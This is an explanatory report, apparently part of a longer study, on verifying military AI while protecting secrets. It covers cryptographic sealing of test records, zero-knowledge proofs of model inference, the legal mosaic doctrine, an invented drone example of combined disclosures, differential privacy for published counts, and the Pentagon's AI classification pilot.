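A hash tree is a neater way to hide the number of records. A computer hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single top code covers them all. A state could publish one top code at noon every day for a tree with 1,024 places, most of them blank. To open one record, it would reveal that record and ten codes, which would let the checker recompute the top code without learning anything about the other records. If each day's top code also covered the previous day's, the state could not quietly replace an old one.

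A rival will also worry that someone could eventually break the hash function. Researchers found two files with the same code under SHA-1, an older function, as experts had expected for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a function and combining the two, so that the seal holds as long as either function remains secure.

### Proving a test on a hidden model

Even a sealed test report is only as reliable as the people who wrote it. Computing on hidden data could let outsiders check the test itself. One method is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that shows a computer carried out a calculation correctly but reveals nothing about the secret inputs.

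Suppose a state publishes a cryptographic code that commits it to the model inside Heron, the invented program that flags possible rocket launchers in drone footage. The checker then sends 1,000 test images. The state runs the model and returns its answers, with a proof that the committed model produced them. Because the state committed to the model before it saw the images, it could not have trained the model on them. In principle, the state could reveal even less by proving only that at least 980 answers matched the checker's key.

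The published demonstrations have used language models, not weapons. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model wrote a reply without revealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With a Meta model, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens, or word fragments, a second on one graphics processor. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that an ordinary processor can check a proof in about 20 seconds. In the same month Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that proves longer texts but doesn't keep the model secret.

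| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | Over 100 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The time ratios are not directly comparable because each team measured against different software. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs from Sable would leak the weights of a secret model, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve would suit a military better, but it doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

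Both systems also produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while most models use decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that each of 192 ordinary replies differed from the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number version on at least one token. Solberg's version agreed with the original on 86% of tokens. A state would have to field the whole-number version of Heron, or its proof would cover a slightly different program from the one in use.

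Scale may be a smaller problem for weapons than for chatbots, since models that recognise vehicles are usually much smaller, and researchers had proved the calculations of image-recognition networks before they attempted language models. There are also faster methods. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that seals every step of a calculation and opens a random part of it. Sealing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model with an older system. However, each opening reveals some of the weights, and the sample might miss a small deviation. Work on proving how a developer trained a model is at a smaller scale, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models of up to 13 billion parameters with 512 tokens.

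As with the mock bomb, none of these proofs shows that the sealed model is the one inside the weapon. Someone would still have to take drones at random from a depot and check that their software's code matches the published one.

### What is ready and what is not

Confidential computing is the main alternative to mathematical proofs. A special processor runs agreed code on encrypted data and releases only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have used such methods to run code that all of them had inspected on data they kept private from each other. He thinks this is good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because companies did not design the processors to resist an attack by the United States or China.

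Harack and colleagues therefore propose that rivals jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Each state would compute codes for its data and models on its own machines. It would later bring the originals to the neutral centre, where a program would check that they matched the codes and followed the agreed rules. Nobody has built such a centre. Harack and colleagues think devices that produce these codes from network traffic might take only months of focused work to develop. Their research list includes testing confidential computing against very sophisticated attackers and designing data centres in containers that militaries could move to undisclosed places. They expect checks on weapons to lag well behind checks on data centres even after such work.

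Sealing paperwork needs none of this research. Altmann points out that the software is already widely used, and Patton and Podvig think states could apply the method to missile silos with public tools. Some practical questions remain, and Altmann wants researchers to systematically study ways of cheating. He also wants separate rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, such as the Wren. These weapons would have to send their data to the control station before hitting the target.

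A state could start sealing records before agreeing on a checker or a sampling rule, since a code commits it only to the content of the record. Waiting would weaken the evidence, because sealing a 2024 test report in 2027 would prove only that the report existed by 2027.

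## How separate disclosures can add up to a military secret

A state may check that each rule, count and test summary it publishes is harmless on its own and still give away a secret, because a rival can combine them. Lawyers and intelligence officers call this the mosaic effect.

In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that a public map from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. Strava had built it from its users' exercise routes, with names removed. In parts of Afghanistan and Syria, few people except foreign soldiers used the app, so their running routes stood out. One run along a fence reveals almost nothing, but many runs together showed where troops lived and which tracks they used. Satellite images already showed many of the bases, so the map mostly added information about activity there. That August the Pentagon banned troops in operational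 areas from using location features on their devices.

GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) mentions an earlier case, in which a military enthusiast's social media posts revealed details of American air operations in Libya in 2011. Neither case involved oversight documents, but a rival who learned a secret from such documents would have no reason to announce it.

### How the argument entered American law

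In 1972 a federal appeals court largely upheld the CIA's right to review what former officer Victor Marchetti wrote about the agency before he published it. The judges reasoned that a fact may look trivial to most people but matter a great deal to someone with "a broad view of the scene". They added that courts know too little about foreign intelligence to identify such facts.

The federal appeals court in Washington took up this reasoning in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War wanted the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to confirm or deny that it had collected their messages. The court refused to make it answer, because a foreign government that had been in touch with several of them could have compared the answers and worked out which communication circuits the agency monitored. The judges compared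 modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocent-looking pieces.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar inference in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The CIA had paid universities and other institutions for research on brainwashing and interrogation in the 1950s and 1960s. Two people asked who had done the work under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The court ruled that the CIA could withhold the researchers' names. It could also withhold the institutions' names, because someone who knew the subject might deduce the researcher from the university. The ruling concerned intelligence sources, not weapons, but it made judges more reluctant to question secrecy claims. A Justice Department brief (1989) described an appeals court that read *Sims* as barring it from second-guessing the CIA director unless there was bad faith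 or some other compelling sign of error.

The rules for classifying documents include the same idea. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional connection that meets the ordinary standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013) repeats these conditions for NASA. An earlier order contained the same rule, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the US Navy's top officer had told his staff to pay more attention to it.

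Officials can classify their own compilation of four public documents, but they can't stop a foreign analyst from making the same one. The rule therefore helps most before the last document is published. It would often be better to decide in advance which piece of information would reveal the secret when combined with the others, and to classify that piece when writing the programme's classification guide.

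### Why critics distrust it

According to *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010), the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but people usually offer it as an argument. Just Security notes that the US government has increasingly used it to resist requests for records since the September 2001 attacks.

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised this use in 2005. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, he said the argument has no limit, because almost any fact could become dangerous in combination with others. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, since the government only has to suggest that unknown adversaries might use the information in some unknown way. He thought agencies would therefore be tempted to use it when their other reasons for secrecy were weak. The likely result is overclassification, meaning that officials keep more secret than national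 security requires.

Pozen's worst example was a case in which the government had closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the press and public. The court accepted the closures without examining what any particular hearing might reveal. It also paraphrased the government's argument that judges could not see how separate pieces of information fit together. Pozen found this a strange reason to trust the government's claim that it could.

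The government replies that its experts know what rivals already have, while a judge sees one document at a time. In *Halkin* the D.C. Circuit agreed that courts owe such claims the "utmost deference" and need only find a reasonable danger to military secrets. Officials can also argue that explaining the mosaic in public would complete it for the rival. These are good reasons not to publish the explanation, but an agency still needs one. The defense secretary gave the judges in *Halkin* a classified statement, so an official can explain the connection without making it public.

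Pozen knew of one request for records in which the mosaic argument had failed by 2005. A reporter, Gerstein, wanted summary statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants that let it delay telling the target. The government said criminals and spies could adjust to the pattern, but the court found this unconvincing and ordered the release. A yearly count of waivers for autonomous weapons is a similar figure, although each waiver counted reveals more when the military programme is small.

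### Four releases about one drone

Suppose a rival's analyst wonders whether an army is rushing out a new version of the Wren, the invented tank-hunting drone, that can find camouflaged tanks. She starts out 5% confident that it is. Over a year she reads four public documents that officials or auditors produced in their ordinary oversight work. The likelihood ratios in the table are invented. Each one takes the earlier documents into account, so she can multiply them.

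| Release | What she concludes | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The number of waivers in force rises from 7 to 8 | At least one more weapon has skipped senior review, for an urgent need | 2 | 10% |
| The Wren vanishes from the list of weapons under test | The army cancelled it, finished testing it or moved it out of sight, and the new waiver makes a move more likely | 3 | 24% |
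| A safety notice closes a range full of old tanks for three weeks | Somebody is testing a weapon against vehicles, so the army has probably not cancelled the Wren | 2 | 39% |
| An audit says a contractor delivered "counter-camouflage software" for small drones late | The urgent need is probably to find hidden tanks | 4 | 72% |

The four ratios multiply to 48, which brings her estimate to 72%. The audit alone, with the same ratio of 4, would have brought it to 17%. She may still be wrong, because the army could have cancelled the Wren and bought the software for another drone. But she now has good reason to send spies or satellites to look at that range.

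The policy office counted waivers, the testing office updated its list, the range warned pilots and the auditors criticised a late delivery. None of them made an obvious mistake, and each could honestly have judged that its own release was harmless.

### Exposing a capability and exposing a weakness

The audit's phrase suggests that the new Wren can find tanks under camouflage nets, which is a capability, and that the Wrens already in service can't, which is a weakness. GAO makes a similar distinction when it warns that an adversary with photographs and manuals could copy military equipment or find vulnerabilities in it.

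A rival can sometimes exploit a weakness the day after learning of it, in this case by buying nets, whereas copying a capability or designing a defence against it may take years. Governments also reveal some capabilities to deter an attack, but they have little reason to reveal weaknesses.

Weaknesses and capabilities also need to stay secret for different lengths of time. The Wren's weakness stops mattering once the army has updated every drone, while a method for seeing through camouflage could stay valuable for decades. Delaying disclosure therefore protects weaknesses better than capabilities. It suits oversight releases quite well, because testers and auditors mostly look for faults.

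### Whether AI makes the connections easier to find

The Pentagon said it restricted its old weapon test reports because adversaries could use AI to combine them. GAO expected AI to make such work faster and more accurate, but did not measure the effect. Through ordinary searching, its investigators started with an identifier from a military press release about a service member who had completed sniper training, and found the person's date of birth and photos of family members.

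The clearest measurement of how much separate disclosures can reveal together concerns private individuals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an AI agent that starts from a few details, typically a name and an employer, and compiles a profile from public sources. More than 90% of the facts it reported were correct, and it did better than human analysts. Each profile took less than 10 minutes and cost under $3.

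They also describe how such an agent could identify an anonymous student. The student posts an email accepting the student's first research paper, with the names blacked out. Another post shows the student's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and universities, so the agent can find the name.

A ministry's records are a harder target than a person's social media. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, wrote public records for 16 invented companies and asked six automated systems, four of them language models, 128 questions about the companies' private affairs. None of the six ever answered 56 of the questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer would have earned most of every system's score. Al Ameen separates the effects with a formula:

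accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate is the share of questions that the public record answers, and reading accuracy is how often a system gets those questions right. Suppose the record answers 30% of the questions, a system reads 80% of these correctly, and lucky guesses on the rest add 20 percentage points. The system scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2, or 44%. Someone who took this score as the leakage rate would overestimate it by 14 percentage points.

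Neither experiment involved military secrets, and Al Ameen tuned his own system on the same invented companies. Together, though, they suggest that AI greatly reduces the work of finding and combining facts that are already public, but can't supply facts missing from the record. Restricting thousands of pages of test reports therefore probably protects more than restricting a one-page yearly count, which any analyst could read in a minute without AI.

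### Remedies and their cost in assurance

A state can delay publication. If it released the waiver count two years late, the army might already have fixed the older Wrens. But legislators and journalists could not question a waiver while it was in force, and the officials who granted it might have left.

Reporting waivers in wider categories, such as "6 to 10", would conceal the rise from 7 to 8, but it would also conceal a rise from 6 to 10, which might show that officials were evading the review. The exact count can still leak when it crosses into a new category. If the count normally moves by one and the reported category changes from "6 to 10" to "11 to 15", the rival can infer that the count is now 11.

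Vaguer wording works the same way as wider categories. When a revealing fact appeared in only one place, Al Ameen could hide it from all four language models by replacing it with a true but less specific statement, which took 40% less editing than deleting it. If the auditors had written "target-recognition software", readers would still have learned about the late delivery, but not what troops lacked in the meantime.

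A state can keep the timing of changes from revealing information by following a fixed schedule. The range could close for the same week every month, whether or not anyone was testing, much as blank entries hide how many records a state has sealed. This would cost money and inconvenience pilots, but it would not reduce assurance, since range closures are not evidence of whether the army controls its AI. The testing office could also update its list once a year and keep every programme on it for two years after testing ends, so that outsiders learn late that testing has stopped.

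Closing the range on a schedule and reporting waivers in bands would remove two of the four clues. If the other ratios stayed the same, the analyst's final estimate would be 39% instead of 72%. If the vaguer audit wording also lowered that clue's ratio from 4 to 1.5, her estimate would be 19%. A sensible ministry would start by changing releases like the range closure, which help a rival but give outsiders no evidence that the AI is under control.

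Someone has to read all the releases together to find dangerous combinations. In the Pentagon, public affairs staff are often the first who could spot one, but operations security specialists decide how to reduce the risk. GAO found that the department's policy on official social media did not mention the office that oversees those specialists.

A single reviewing office could also use the mosaic argument to block the release of anything embarrassing, including an audit. The office should therefore have to write down which public facts, combined with the draft, would reveal a secret, and what that secret is. A cleared auditor or a parliamentary committee could then read the explanation.

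The office could also test its claims by asking analysts without access to secrets to work out what the Wren is for. Suppose 12 analysts use only public records and 3 of them guess correctly, while another 12 get the same records and the draft audit. If 9 of the second group guess correctly, the draft is dangerous. If 4 do, it probably adds little, since 3 analysts guessed correctly without it. The test would take time, and the analysts would need to keep quiet about what they worked out.

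### Adding random noise to counts

A state can also publish a slightly wrong number on purpose. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, sets an exact limit on what such a number can reveal. The US Census Bureau used it to protect people's answers in the 2020 census.

For a count of waivers, a computer draws a random number and adds it to the true count. Small random numbers are more likely than large ones, and the probability falls with size in proportion to:

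e^(−ε × size of the noise)

Here e is the constant 2.718, and ε, the privacy loss, is a number the state chooses. If the true count is 8 instead of 7, the noise needed to produce any given published figure changes by one. The probability of that figure then changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. This is the largest likelihood ratio the rival can get from the figure, so a rival who was 50% sure that the Wren had a waiver could become at most 62% sure.

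Privacy losses add up. If the state publishes four counts that include the same waiver, perhaps one a year, and draws fresh noise each time, the rival can multiply four ratios of up to e^0.5. The total loss is then 2, so the rival's odds can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The last column shows the highest confidence a rival could reach after starting at 5%.

| Releases at a loss of 0.5 each | Total loss | Largest change in odds | Highest confidence from 5% |
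| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 8% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 times | 28% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 times | 89% |

These are worst cases, and a rival would usually learn much less. They assume that the Wren adds no more than one to each count, and they cover only the counts, so a closed range or a careless audit still adds its own ratio. In the four-release example, noise at this level would lower the first ratio only from 2 to at most 1.65, and it can't be added to the other three releases because they aren't numbers. A state that uses noise should decide in advance how much total loss it will accept, and stop releasing counts or add more noise when it reaches that limit.

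Adding noise to published counts greatly reduces the assurance they give when the counts are small. At a privacy loss of 0.5, the published figure is within 6 of the truth 95% of the time, so a true count of 8 waivers could appear as 2 or 14. Outsiders could not tell whether the number had doubled. The same noise would hardly matter for the Pentagon's 378 reported AI use cases.

A government could also announce a flattering figure and blame the difference from the true count on noise. It can't prove its honesty by publishing the random number it added, or by drawing that number from a public source, because the rival could then subtract it and recover the true count. It could instead make a cryptographic commitment to the random number before adding it to the count, and reveal the number only to a cleared auditor.

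### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The Pentagon is testing AI on decisions about which pieces of information become public. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the pilot in a memo of 5 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a small-scale version must be working within 180 days, or by early April 2027. The pilot uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, in which an authorised official first decides that something is secret. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way.

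DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that an Air Force notice in August described the existing process as one in which hundreds of officials work with outdated software, error rates are high and overclassification is frequent. There is also a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Faster and more consistent decisions could release a good deal of oversight evidence that doesn't need to be secret.

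Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human error but could also make its own mistakes faster. He warned that an adversary might piece together sensitive information from separately declassified items, and that a system like this could speed up that process. A tool that judges each document correctly could still release all four pieces of the Wren mosaic.

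The same tool might catch the problem if engineers designed it to compare each draft with everything already public, which no human reviewer has time to do. Published accounts of the memo don't mention such a check. The Pentagon also did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use. The Pentagon could publish how often ACME and human officials disagree, and how often a second reviewer sides with each. A rival would learn nothing about any weapon from those rates, and outsiders could use them to help judge whether the tool was hiding too much.
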